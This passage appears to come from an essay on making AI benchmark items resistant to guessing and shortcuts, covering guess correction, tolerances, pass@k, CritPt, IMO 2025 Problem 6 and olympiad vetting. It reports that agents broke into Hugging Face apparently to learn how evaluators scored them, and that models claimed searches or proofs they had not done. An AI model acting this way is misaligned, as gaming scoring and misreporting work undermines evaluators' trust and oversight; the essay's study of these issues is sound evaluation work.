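Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates weak from strong test takers. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the success rate the curve approaches as ability falls. The model assumes that a single ability accounts for performance on every item, that answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, and that *c* is the same for everyone. The last assumption is doubtful for AI models. On Ovcharov's legal items, the strongest models were far better than the weak ones at finding the key when the question was hidden,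 and skill at guessing numerical answers may also grow with ability. Estimating *c* also takes results from many weak test takers, but an evaluator may have only a few dozen models.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) provides real data for checking the correction. The researchers took simple sums and changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication. In one condition they gave the models neither the rule nor any examples of it, so the models could not work out the answers. Most of the eleven models still scored between 17% and 20%, because some answers are the same under both sets of rules, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2. When the researchers removed those items, no model scored above 0.4%. The guess probability was therefore about 0.2, although the answer could have been any number. This probability varied widely with the rule. Reversing the sign of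 the result never left the ordinary answer correct, while rotating the digits of each number did so in 65% of cases.

After seeing 512 worked examples of the rule, Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3%. Correcting that score with *g* = 0.198, its score without examples, gives 39%. But the model scored 44.1% on the items where the ordinary answer was wrong, so the correction subtracted too much. With examples, the model probably no longer used ordinary arithmetic every time it failed to apply the rule, so its wrong attempts matched the key less often than before. A guess probability measured under one set of conditions may be wrong under another.

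An evaluator can also penalize wrong guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of its scores subtracts points for wrong answers and treats an admission of ignorance as neutral. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong. That discourages wild guesses, but a model that expects to be right will still guess, and the grader can't tell whether it derived its answer or confidently guessed it from symmetry.

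### Tolerances

Evaluators usually accept numerical answers within some tolerance, because two correct calculations can differ in the last digits. A wider tolerance also lets in more guesses. Suppose a solver knows that a length is between 1 and 10 metres and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 2 metres is as likely as 2 to 4. With a 5% tolerance, a guess *G* is accepted if the key lies between *G*/1.05 and *G*/0.95. Unless *G* is near one end of the range, the probability of that is

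ln(1.05/0.95)/ln 10 ≈ 0.043.

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

| Tolerance | Answer known to within a factor of 10 | Answer known to within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 14.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

An expert can often estimate a physical quantity to within a factor of two, so a 5% tolerance may accept more guesses than it seems to. But a very tight tolerance rejects correct solutions that include early rounding. The author can work out how much the answer varies between legitimate methods and set the tolerance just above that. No tolerance will stop a solver whose guess leads to the exact value, as with the equal numbers above.

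### Repeated attempts

Pass@*k* counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, so each extra attempt gives the model another chance to guess the answer. If the chance of guessing correctly on each attempt is *g* = 0.05, ten independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Averaging the results of the *k* attempts does not inflate the score in this way.

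Real attempts are seldom independent. A model that makes the same guess every time gains nothing from ten tries, while one that deliberately varies its guesses can gain more than the formula predicts because it never repeats a wrong answer. The solver in the first table would succeed 26% of the time if it could submit 1, 0 and 2.

Requiring several correct answers makes guessing less likely to succeed. If a model must be right in at least four of five independent attempts, and each guess has a 5% chance of being right, it passes by guessing only about three times in 100,000. But a model that makes the same lucky guess every time will always pass, so a model can be consistently right without having derived the answer.

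### How CritPt's authors tried to prevent guessing

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics benchmark with rules against guessing. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each about as demanding as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. They published one as an example and kept the answers to the other 70 private.

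The question writers' main concern was that results in physics often take the same few values, such as 0, 1/2 or π, however complicated the system. Some quantities are universal, meaning that they have the same value in systems with very different microscopic details, so a solver can state the value without analysing the system in the question. The writers therefore chose quantities that depend on the details, and most final answers contain at least one in a complicated form, such as a decimal to several places, a large whole number or a long formula.

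If an answer has several parts, the grader gives credit only when all of them are correct. If a formula could be written in too many equivalent ways, the model submits a short program instead, and the grader runs it on test cases that physicists chose. The physicists also set the tolerance for each numerical answer, and exact results must match to 12 significant digits.

A few challenges needed yes/no answers. The writers turned each into a set of related questions, with credit only for getting the whole set right. Four independent yes/no questions cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to about 6%. Related questions reduce it less, and if a single assumption about the physics settles all four, the chance is still 50%.

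The published example has an answer that is hard to guess. It describes a circuit that prepares a state of several quantum bits and can detect some of its own errors, and the solver must find how closely the final state matches the intended one. The answer is a ratio of two long polynomials in the error rate *p*, with coefficients such as 32768/253125.

An easier question from the same example has a much simpler answer but is still hard to guess. It asks for the probability that a circuit with two two-bit gates produces the right state, when each gate goes wrong with probability *p*. A hasty solver would answer (1 − *p*)², the chance that neither gate fails. But 3 of the 15 equally likely errors leave the state unchanged, so the correct answer is (1 − 4*p*/5)². Three models that Zhu and colleagues ran without a separate reasoning stage got this wrong in all five attempts, while o3, o4-mini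 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting were right every time. The question resists guessing because careless and careful reasoning lead to different answers. This is more useful than asking for a long string of digits, because it also works against guesses at the crux.

Finding a correct answer by repeated guessing on the benchmark's grading server is slow, because the server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, returns only the overall accuracy, and limits each account to ten submissions a day.

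### CritPt scores, and faults in the items

In September 2025 the best score on CritPt was GPT-5's 5.7%, which rose to 10.6% with a tool for running code and 12.6% with web search as well. Resistance to guessing matters most when scores are this low. If the guess probability had been 5%, a score of 5.7% would have meant that GPT-5 solved fewer than 1% of the challenges without guessing. By late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

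Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit in which physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks, including CritPt, had marked wrong. Most of these cases were caused by incorrect keys, unclear questions or grading errors. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of the 250 answers reviewed contained real physics errors.

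*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt as published and 94.4% on the 54 challenges that remained after physicists repaired or excluded the flawed ones. The two scores are not comparable, because the second is a pass@4 score. If all 54 challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that was right 51% of the time on a single attempt would solve about 94.4% of them at least once in four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on one attempt could therefore be anywhere from about 51% to 94%.

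Complicated keys may make such faults harder to catch, since nobody can tell at a glance that a coefficient of 32768/253125 is wrong. Complicated keys are unlikely to be the main cause, because the audit found the same kinds of fault in the other five benchmarks. But an author who makes an answer harder to guess should expect to spend more time checking it. A corrected version, CritPt v2, has since come out. At its release, seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now uses the other 40 as a harder test.

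### Scoring several variants of an item

Another defence is to ask the same question with different numbers. Yao and colleagues replaced constants in AMC and AIME problems with variables and generated up to five variants of each problem. Their loose score is the average accuracy over the variants, and their strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant. If guesses on different variants were independent, a model with a 5% chance of guessing each answer would get all five right about three times in ten million.

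| Model and contest | Original problems | Variants, loose | Variants, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high, AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS, AIME 2024 | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and attribute its large drops to contamination and inconsistent reasoning. But a strict score falls even when a model hasn't guessed or memorised anything. A model that knows the method but slips in 5% of its attempts will solve all five variants only 77% of the time. Light-R1 did as well on the new numbers as on the old ones, so nearly all of its drop comes from the all-or-nothing rule. A drop in the loose score is better evidence that a model relied on memory or luck on the original problems. Qwen2.5-MATH's loose score fell by over a third, although some of the new numbers may also have made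 the calculations harder.

The strict scores also show that successes on variants are not independent. If o4-mini-high had an independent 87% chance of solving each variant, it would solve all five about half the time. Allowing for the few problems without variants raises its expected strict score to about 56%. Its actual strict score was 76.7%, because it tended to solve either every variant of a problem or few of them. A model that understands some problems and not others would produce this pattern, but a shortcut can produce it too.

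One problem asks for the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1, and the variants replace 1 with another number, *a*. The region consists of four tilted squares with a total area of 8*a*². A solver that guesses 8 for the original and knows that area grows with the square of length will get every variant right. Another problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45°. The variants change the slopes but keep the angle at 45°, so the same guess is correct for all of them. The guess that *x*, *y* and *z* are equal also works whatever their sum is.

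Suppose a model gets 20% of variants right on problems it cannot solve. If its guesses are independent, it will get all five variants right on only 0.03% of those problems. If its 20% comes from a shortcut that works on every variant of a fifth of the problems, it will get all five right on 20% of them. Changing the numbers exposes a remembered answer but not a guess that adapts to the numbers, so the author needs at least one variant on which the tempting guess fails, such as a version of the sum problem that asks about *x*²*y* + *y*²*z* + *z*²*x*.

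### Asking for an answer without working

The most direct way to estimate guess probability is to ask models to answer immediately. The evaluator switches off any separate reasoning stage, asks for only the final answer, and limits the response length so that the model cannot work through the problem. The evaluator repeats this many times with several models and grades the responses by the item's usual rule. If a model gives 20 wrong answers in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes about 60 wrong answers in a row to bring that limit below 5%. If half of the wrong answers are the same number, that number is the tempting guess, and the author can make sure that no variant has it as the key.

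The result is only a rough estimate of *g*. It is too high when a model answers correctly at once because it remembers the item or can do the necessary reasoning without writing it out. It can be too low because a model that has worked on a problem at length and failed may still have found the answer's sign and rough size, or a pattern in small cases, and can then guess much better than one that has only read the stem. A high success rate is a good reason to inspect an item, but a low one does not show that a stronger model would also fail to guess it.

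Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5 on CritPt at its lowest reasoning setting, with no reasoning tokens, and it solved none of the 70 challenges in five attempts at each. The model was still told to show its derivation and wrote about 2,300 tokens per challenge, so it had more opportunity to reason than it would in a baseline that allows no working. Its failure suggests that few of the answers are easy to guess, at least for a model of that strength.

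Withholding information from the stem gives a cleaner measurement, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues left out the rule. An evaluator could do the same with an expert item by removing a condition that the answer depends on, such as the requirement that the three numbers add up to 15. The model then cannot determine the answer by reasoning, so the evaluator does not need to limit how long it reasons. If it still gives the key, it has either guessed the missing condition or seen the item before.

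## Extrapolating from small cases, recalling formulas and searching by computer

A solver can do real work on a problem and still skip the key step. It may calculate the first few cases correctly, quote a true formula or run a thorough search, and then give an answer it has not derived. Removing multiple-choice options or asking for a complicated number does little to prevent these shortcuts, because the solver calculates the final answer from something it guessed earlier.

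### Extending a pattern

*Place n points on a circle and join every pair with a chord, so that no three chords cross at the same point. Into how many regions do the chords cut the disc?* For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31 regions, but a solver who keeps doubling expects 32. For 12 points the count is 562, while doubling gives 2,048.

The item looks safe from guessing, but a solver can take differences instead of doubling. The differences between the first five counts are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The differences between those are 1, 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, and finally 1. If the solver assumes that the last row stays at 1 and adds back up, the next count is 31. This is the same as drawing a polynomial of degree 4 through the five values, and it gives the right count for every *n*. The chords start with one region, and each chord and each crossing adds one more.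 Every four points produce exactly one crossing, so the count is

1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

This polynomial has degree 4, so five values determine it. A solver who takes differences can find the formula from those values without knowing its degree. But the five values are no evidence that the guess is right, because a polynomial of degree 4 or less passes through any five values, so the solver needs a sixth count to test the formula.

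### Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad

In the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a guess can fit many small cases and still be wrong. Matilda lays rectangular tiles without overlaps on a grid of 2025 rows and 2025 columns, and must leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The problem asks for the smallest number of tiles she needs.

*IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the answer as 2,112 tiles, which is 2025 + 2·45 − 3, and the general formula for an *n* × *n* grid as *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up. The obvious plan, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes far more. The squares just above and below the diagonal then all need different tiles, since a rectangle containing two of them would also contain an uncovered square. That makes 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for this grid.

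In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to solve the problem, and it answered 4,048. When they told it to check small grids by computer, it found that a 4 × 4 grid needs only five tiles, not six, and switched to the formula (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down.

| *n* | Fewest tiles | 2*n* − 2 | (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
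| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 9 | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| 2025 | 2,112 | 4,048 | 3,037 |

The new formula is wrong, although it agrees with all seven grids from *n* = 2 to *n* = 8. Because a straight line has only two numbers to adjust, this agreement seems to support it much more strongly than five values support a polynomial of degree 4. The true formula is a curve, and GPT-5's line is its tangent at *n* = 4, rounded up to a whole number. The curve bends so gently that the two round to the same values up to *n* = 8, but at *n* = 2025 the line is 925 tiles too high.

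GPT-5 found the right formula after the researchers pointed out that 2025 is 45² and told it to look at grids of size 4, 9, 16 and 25. It found tilings with 5, 12, 21 and 32 tiles, which fit *k*² + 2*k* − 3 when *n* = *k*². The hint singled out the feature of *n* on which the formula depends, so it gave more help than a general heuristic, which is how Wu and colleagues describe it. The correct guess also rested on weaker data than the wrong one. Exhaustive search is infeasible at *n* = 16, so 21 and 32 were presumably the sizes of good tilings, not proven minimums.

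For *n* = 9, GPT-5 drew four 3 × 3 tiles in the middle and eight smaller ones around the edge. In general, for *n* = *k*², the tiling has (*k* − 1)² tiles of size *k* × *k* and 4(*k* − 1) smaller ones around the edge, for a total of *k*² + 2*k* − 3.

Proving that no tiling uses fewer is much harder. One way is to find a large set of covered squares, no two of which can share a tile. Going down the rows, the column numbers of the uncovered squares form a list of *n* different numbers. Let *a* be the length of the longest increasing sequence that you can pick out of this list without reordering it, and *b* the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres says that *ab* ≥ *n*, so *a* + *b* ≥ 2√*n*, which explains the square root in the answer. *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (lean-tom, 2026) uses the same theorem in a complete proof of about 4,700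 lines that the proof checker Lean accepts.

A model can substitute testing for derivation even at this step. In a condensed transcript from Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro proposes a rule for choosing the squares and tries it on 100 random arrangements with *n* = 10. It reports that the rule worked 98% of the time and claims to have established the bound. But the bound has to hold for every arrangement, so the two failures mean the rule still needs repair.

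### How AI systems have done on it

Only six of about 600 contestants solved Problem 6, and as of December 2025, Wu and colleagues knew of no AI system that had publicly scored a point on it unaided. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model had to work without tools or internet access, so it could not count tilings by computer. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and it solved the other five problems but not this one.

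Systems that can run code have since done much better on problems of this kind. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard contest problems that includes Problem 6. The agents scored 93.75% and reached 2,112 on Problem 6, while GPT-5.5 on its own scored 80.21%. The answer had been public for months by then, so reaching 2,112 no longer shows that a model worked it out or even guessed well.

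Some smaller models were still failing in 2026. *QED-Nano* (2026) and *ComBench* (2026) each report a model that scored 0 out of 7. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reproduces another failed proof, which shows why the diagonal is tempting. The proof relies on the claim that the columns can always be reordered to bring the uncovered squares onto the diagonal, with the tiles moving along with them. But reordering can split a tile, so the number of tiles may change.

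### Altering problems to hide the pattern

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make existing problems harder to answer from memory or by guessing. Their IMO-AnswerBench contains 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Experts and language models reworded the problems, renamed objects, changed numbers, substituted variables or added irrelevant information.

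One problem, from a 2005 American team selection test, involves 2*n* sets with *m* elements each. Any two sets share at most one element, and every element belongs to exactly two sets. The original asks for the largest possible *m* in terms of *n*. The altered version fixes *n* at 25, giving 50 sets, and adds a list of random integers and a function, both irrelevant. Luong and colleagues fixed *n* to make the pattern harder to guess, but a solver can still try four sets, then six. The largest *m* is 3 for four sets and 5 for six, which suggests 2*n* − 1, or 49 for 50 sets. That is correct, because each set must share each of its elements with a different one of the other 49. Problem 6 also has a fixed *n*, but this approach fails there because the small cases suggest the wrong formula.

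Luong and colleagues also rewrote problems whose answers were too easy to guess. In one, an expression equals 0 when *m* is odd and 1 when *m* is even. The altered item asks for the sum of its squares from *m* = 1 to *m* = 2025, which is 1,012. A solver is unlikely to guess that number, but one who tries *m* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 will see 0, 1, 0, 1 and can work out the sum. They also replaced a yes/no question with one that asks for the smallest whole number with a certain property. The new answer, 3, is harder to guess than "yes" but is still one of the first numbers a guesser would try.

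The alterations lowered scores only slightly, as the results in the paper's appendix show.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Drop (points) | Drop in combinatorics | Drop in number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 | 5.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
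| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

The appendix text gives a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, but the largest gap for that model in the appendix's results is 6.3 points. Three of the five models had their largest drops in combinatorics, where guessing from small cases is often possible, but o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had theirs in algebra. Luong and colleagues did not test each kind of alteration separately, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from fixing *n* and how much from new wording or from models' memory of the originals.

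### Recalling or postulating a formula

A solver can also assume what form the answer takes and adjust it until it fits. Luong and colleagues describe o3's attempt at a problem that asks for all strictly increasing functions *g* that take every real value and satisfy *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. The model tried *g*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, found *a* = 5 and *b* = 0, and gave 5*x* as the only solution. That answer is correct, but o3 had considered only straight lines, and the main difficulty of the problem is ruling out all the other functions.

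In physics, a solver can often guess the form of an answer from its units. *A uniform rod of length L hangs from one end. What is the period of its small swings?* The answer must be a number times √(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A solver may remember that the number is 2π for a weight on a string and use it here. The result has the right units and grows with *L* as it should, so the usual quick checks don't reveal the error. But the rod's mass is spread along its length, so the correct period is 2π√(2*L*/3*g*), about 18% shorter.

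An unusual setting doesn't prevent recall if it also has a known answer. In the elastic-rope item from Ren and colleagues, the catenary, the familiar curve of a hanging chain, would have been wrong, but the model recalled that this kind of rope hangs in a parabola.

Chemistry items often ask the solver to identify a substance, and the solver can check substances it remembers against the data in the stem. Ren and colleagues describe an item about a salt that is 40.0% metal by mass. If the rest of the salt has relative mass *A* per metal atom, the metal must have relative atomic mass 2*A*/3. A solver can use this equation to test common salts.

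| Rest of the salt | *A* | Metal mass required | Closest metal of the right charge | Metal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonate | 60.0 | 40.0 | Calcium, 40.1 | 40.0% |
| Sulphate | 96.1 | 64.0 | Copper, 63.5 | 39.8% |
| Nitrate | 62.0 | 41.3 | Potassium, 39.1 | 38.7% |
| Chloride | 35.5 | 23.6 | Sodium, 23.0 | 39.3% |

The model that Ren and colleagues observed went through salts it recalled until one had the right percentage, without setting up the equation. If the stem had given the percentage as "about 40%", copper sulphate would have passed the same check as calcium carbonate, and the model's answer would have depended on which it recalled first.

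The same thing happens with sequences. Ren and colleagues describe a model that was asked to find a formula for a sequence beginning 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that the *n*th term is *nα* rounded down, used the tenth term, 16, to estimate *α* as about 1.6, and chose the golden ratio, 1.618…, because it fitted. Any value of *α* from 1.6 up to 1.625 gives the same first ten terms. The only reason to prefer the golden ratio was that it often appears in sequences of this kind.

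### Is a conclusive search a shortcut?

Ren and colleagues unfairly class the search for six consecutive primes with a known 32-digit product as a shortcut. The model searched near the sixth root of the product, which must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes. Moving to the next run of six primes always increases the product, so at most one run can match. These two facts prove the answer even without the theorem on prime factorisation. Their instructions to models also allow a search when a problem has no analytic solution, provided the model shows that the search is complete. This item has no obvious analytic solution, so the search should count as legitimate under that rule.

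The label is fairer if the model did not carry out the search, because the claimed search then proves nothing. The range, from 200,130 to 200,200, contains 35 odd numbers, and testing one by hand can mean dividing it by every odd prime up to 443. A model that cannot run code may skip this work and claim to have done it. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but an expert found that it was 23² × 1867.

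Search is a true shortcut when there are infinitely many candidates, because it can find every solution without proving that there are no others. One example is the problem *Find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which 3ᵃ − 2ᵇ = 1.* A computer immediately finds (1, 1) and (2, 3), which are the only solutions, but ruling out others requires a proof. If *b* is at least 2, then 3ᵃ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so *a* must be even. Writing *a* = 2*c* gives (3ᶜ − 1)(3ᶜ + 1) = 2ᵇ. Both factors must be powers of two, and they differ by 2, so they are 2 and 4.

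### What changes when a model can run code

With code, a model can solve the six-primes item in a few lines and a fraction of a second, so the item tests little more than the ability to write those lines. Code helps less with Problem 6. There are about 21 trillion ways to place the uncovered squares on a 16 × 16 grid, and the solver must then look for tiles for each one, so no program can try every arrangement on the full grid. Code can still solve small cases reliably. These were enough for GPT-5 to reject its first formula, but they also led it to a second wrong one.

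Code also weakens items adapted from proof problems. In the original version of one IMO-AnswerBench problem, contestants had to prove that an angle is 45°. In the altered version, the answer is a third of that angle in degrees. A solver can assign coordinates to the points, compute the angle to ten decimal places and answer 15 without any geometric argument.

Wu and colleagues argue in their later paper that relying heavily on brute force can hide a problem's structure and lead to searches that never finish. Their system includes a supervising agent that can forbid further code and make the other agents reason from the results they already have.

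Before judging how well an item resists shortcuts, an author therefore has to decide whether solvers may run code. If so, the author can compute as many small cases as a solver could and see which simple formulas fit them. This would have shown that the most tempting formula is wrong in Problem 6 but right in the chord item once the solver takes differences.

### HorizonMath's rules against search

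*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems designed with code in mind. All but ten were unsolved when Wang and colleagues chose them. Each problem must have an explicit answer, such as a number or a graph, that a program can check. It must also require long reasoning, resist standard algorithms, and come from real research rather than being invented for the test. Wang and colleagues left out whole classes of problems that can be solved by known methods, including symbolic integration and gradient descent, which improves a numerical solution in small steps.

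Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a constant. A solver might calculate the constant numerically and then try combinations of π, square roots and other familiar quantities until one matches. To guard against this, HorizonMath's prompts show at most five significant figures, while the grader normally compares 20. If a solver tries a million formulas whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about ten will match a number such as 1.7743 by accident, so five figures cannot identify the right one. The chance that any will match by accident to 20 figures is negligible.

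This rule works only if the solver cannot find more digits itself. Some stems define the constant by an integral, which a model that can run code can evaluate to arbitrary precision.

Wang and colleagues also forbid answers that contain numerical integration, root-finding, infinite series or typed-in decimals, and a language model checks for violations. The table shows how many of each model's answers were accepted, and how many matched the required number but broke these rules.

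| Model | Accepted | Right number, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a coding agent | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 |

Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have appeared to solve more than half of the benchmark. The checker can err in both directions, but its errors would have to be very common to change this conclusion.

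HorizonMath does not require a derivation, so a model that guessed a formula would get the same credit as one that derived it. One accepted answer, from GPT-5.4 Pro, expresses an integral from a physics paper in terms of the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial, and agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues treat such a match as a strong conjecture, not a proof. Equal credit is reasonable for a benchmark of discovery, since a correct new formula is valuable however someone found it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can derive formulas would need to ask for more than the formula.

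### Finding the answer online

A model with web search may be able to look up the answer instead of solving the item. Chen's notes gave the answer to Problem 6 by 20 July 2025, within days of the contest. The notes also contain the general formula, so changing the size of the grid would not have helped much. Models do use published solutions, as they did with the security walkthroughs in Hamin and Edelman's cases.

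A model can't look up the answer to an unsolved problem, but this protection ends once someone publishes a solution. Wang and colleagues publish the solutions that GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol found to six of HorizonMath's open problems, so the answers to those six are now online.

If an evaluation is meant to measure research with ordinary tools, the model deserves credit for finding a known result. Scores with and without web access then measure different things, and averaging them would obscure both. GPT-5 made a small gain on CritPt when it had web search as well as code, which could reflect better physics, better references or both.

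The design of an item also cannot stop agents from attacking the scoring system. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

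## How mathematics olympiads vet their problems

People who set mathematics contests have dealt with lucky guesses and half-proved answers for decades, and some have published detailed accounts of how they check their problems. Olympiads such as the IMO ask for proofs, so contestants gain little by guessing. Short-answer contests such as the AIME mark only the final answer, as most AI benchmarks do, so their setters have to write problems whose answers are hard to guess.

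### From national proposals to the IMO paper

The IMO's *Regulations* invite every participating country except the host to propose up to six problems, with solutions. The problems must be new and must not have been used in or suggested for another competition. A committee appointed by the host then selects a shortlist. For the 2026 contest, countries had until 17 April to send proposals, and the team leaders received the shortlist on 10 July, five days before the first paper.

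The leaders and a chair form the jury, which chooses the six contest problems from the shortlist by majority vote. Leaders must tell the jury if they, their team or anyone who helped prepare the team already knows a shortlisted problem. This check relies on the memory and honesty of people who have read many contest problems. Leaders may not communicate with their contestants until the second paper is over, except in an emergency, and everyone must keep the shortlist secret until the next year's IMO has ended.

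The jury also approves a marking scheme for each problem before the contest, so nobody can adjust it to suit a particular team's solutions. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The team's leader and deputy assess it, and markers from the host organisation, called coordinators, assess it independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score, and the jury settles any dispute that the senior coordinators cannot resolve. For the host's own contestants, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem act as coordinators.

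### What an answer is worth without a proof

Olympiad coach Evan Chen (vEnhance) notes in his blog post *FrontierMath* (2024) that many IMO problems have no "answer". When there is one, it is usually easy to guess but hard to prove. Chen, who has marked at the IMO, considers this fine because coordinators read the proofs.

*Remarks on English* (Chen, 2023) describes the unwritten scale for marking olympiad solutions, mainly in American contests. A full solution earns 7 points, one with a tiny slip earns 6, and one with a small gap outside the main idea earns 5. Unfinished work earns 2 points for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress, and 0 for busy work or special cases. The scale doesn't list a correct answer without a proof, which would usually earn nothing, though a problem's own marking scheme could award a point for it.

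One of Chen's examples is a problem from the 2014 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The polynomial *x*⁴ + *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d* has four real zeros, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and *b* − *d* is at least 5. Contestants must find the smallest possible value of (*x*₁² + 1)(*x*₂² + 1)(*x*₃² + 1)(*x*₄² + 1). A solver can guess that the zeros are all equal, try 1, find that *b* − *d* is exactly 5, and answer 2⁴ = 16. A contest that marked only answers would give this solver full marks for checking one special case. The crux is to show that the product always equals (*b* − *d* − 1)² + (*a* − *c*)², which can't be less than 4² = 16.

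Contest writers call it a fakesolve when someone reaches an answer by an argument that doesn't prove it. Chen's common examples include assuming something that seems obvious but is the main difficulty, stating the key claims without proof, and missing a case. Under Chen's rule for how much detail a proof needs, a contestant loses points if someone who had not solved the problem could have written the same words.

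### Contests that mark only the answer

The AIME has 15 questions, and the score is the number of correct answers. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, gives no partial credit and deducts nothing for wrong answers (MAA, 2008), so guessing cannot lower a score.

Many problems do not naturally have an answer from 0 to 999, so setters convert the answer. If it is a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, they ask for *m* + *n*. This adds little protection, because a solver who guesses that a probability is 2/3 can work out that the answer is 5. For large numbers, setters ask for the remainder after division by 1,000. If a count is 6,322, the answer is 322, so a rough estimate of 6,000 does not help, but a solver who has guessed the right formula still gets the mark.

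The AMC discourages guessing by giving points for a blank answer, but less strongly than it once did. According to the AoPS Wiki, a community reference site on mathematics contests, a blank earned 2.5 points in the early 2000s, then 2, and now earns 1.5. A correct answer earns 6 points, so the chance of being right at which a guess breaks even has fallen from 42% to 33% to 25%. Under the 2.5-point rule, a student had to eliminate three of the five options before guessing was worthwhile, but now eliminating two is enough.

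HMMT (2025), a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, requires exact, simplified answers, such as a fraction in lowest terms or an expression with roots. It normally gives no partial credit, so an estimate of 1.41 earns nothing if the answer is √2. Contestants also have less to check a guess against than on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

### Test-solving step by step

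Test-solving means having people attempt a draft problem before they see its solution. vEnhance (2020), in *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes*, explains how it works for the USEMO, an American proof contest:

1. Authors submit problems with full solutions over five to ten weeks. They may not submit them elsewhere before the USEMO takes place.
2. The organiser puts about 20 of them, or 30 at most, in random order, because reviewers' ratings are biased when the order suggests difficulty. This is also the best time to edit the problems, since fewer people will check any later change.
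3. Between 10 and 25 reviewers work on the problems for six to eight weeks. They receive the solutions only about halfway through.
4. The reviewers rate each problem's difficulty and quality, and write comments and alternative solutions. The organiser gives the comments more weight than the ratings.
5. The organiser drafts the paper, and five to ten people who have not seen any of the problems try it under exam-like conditions.

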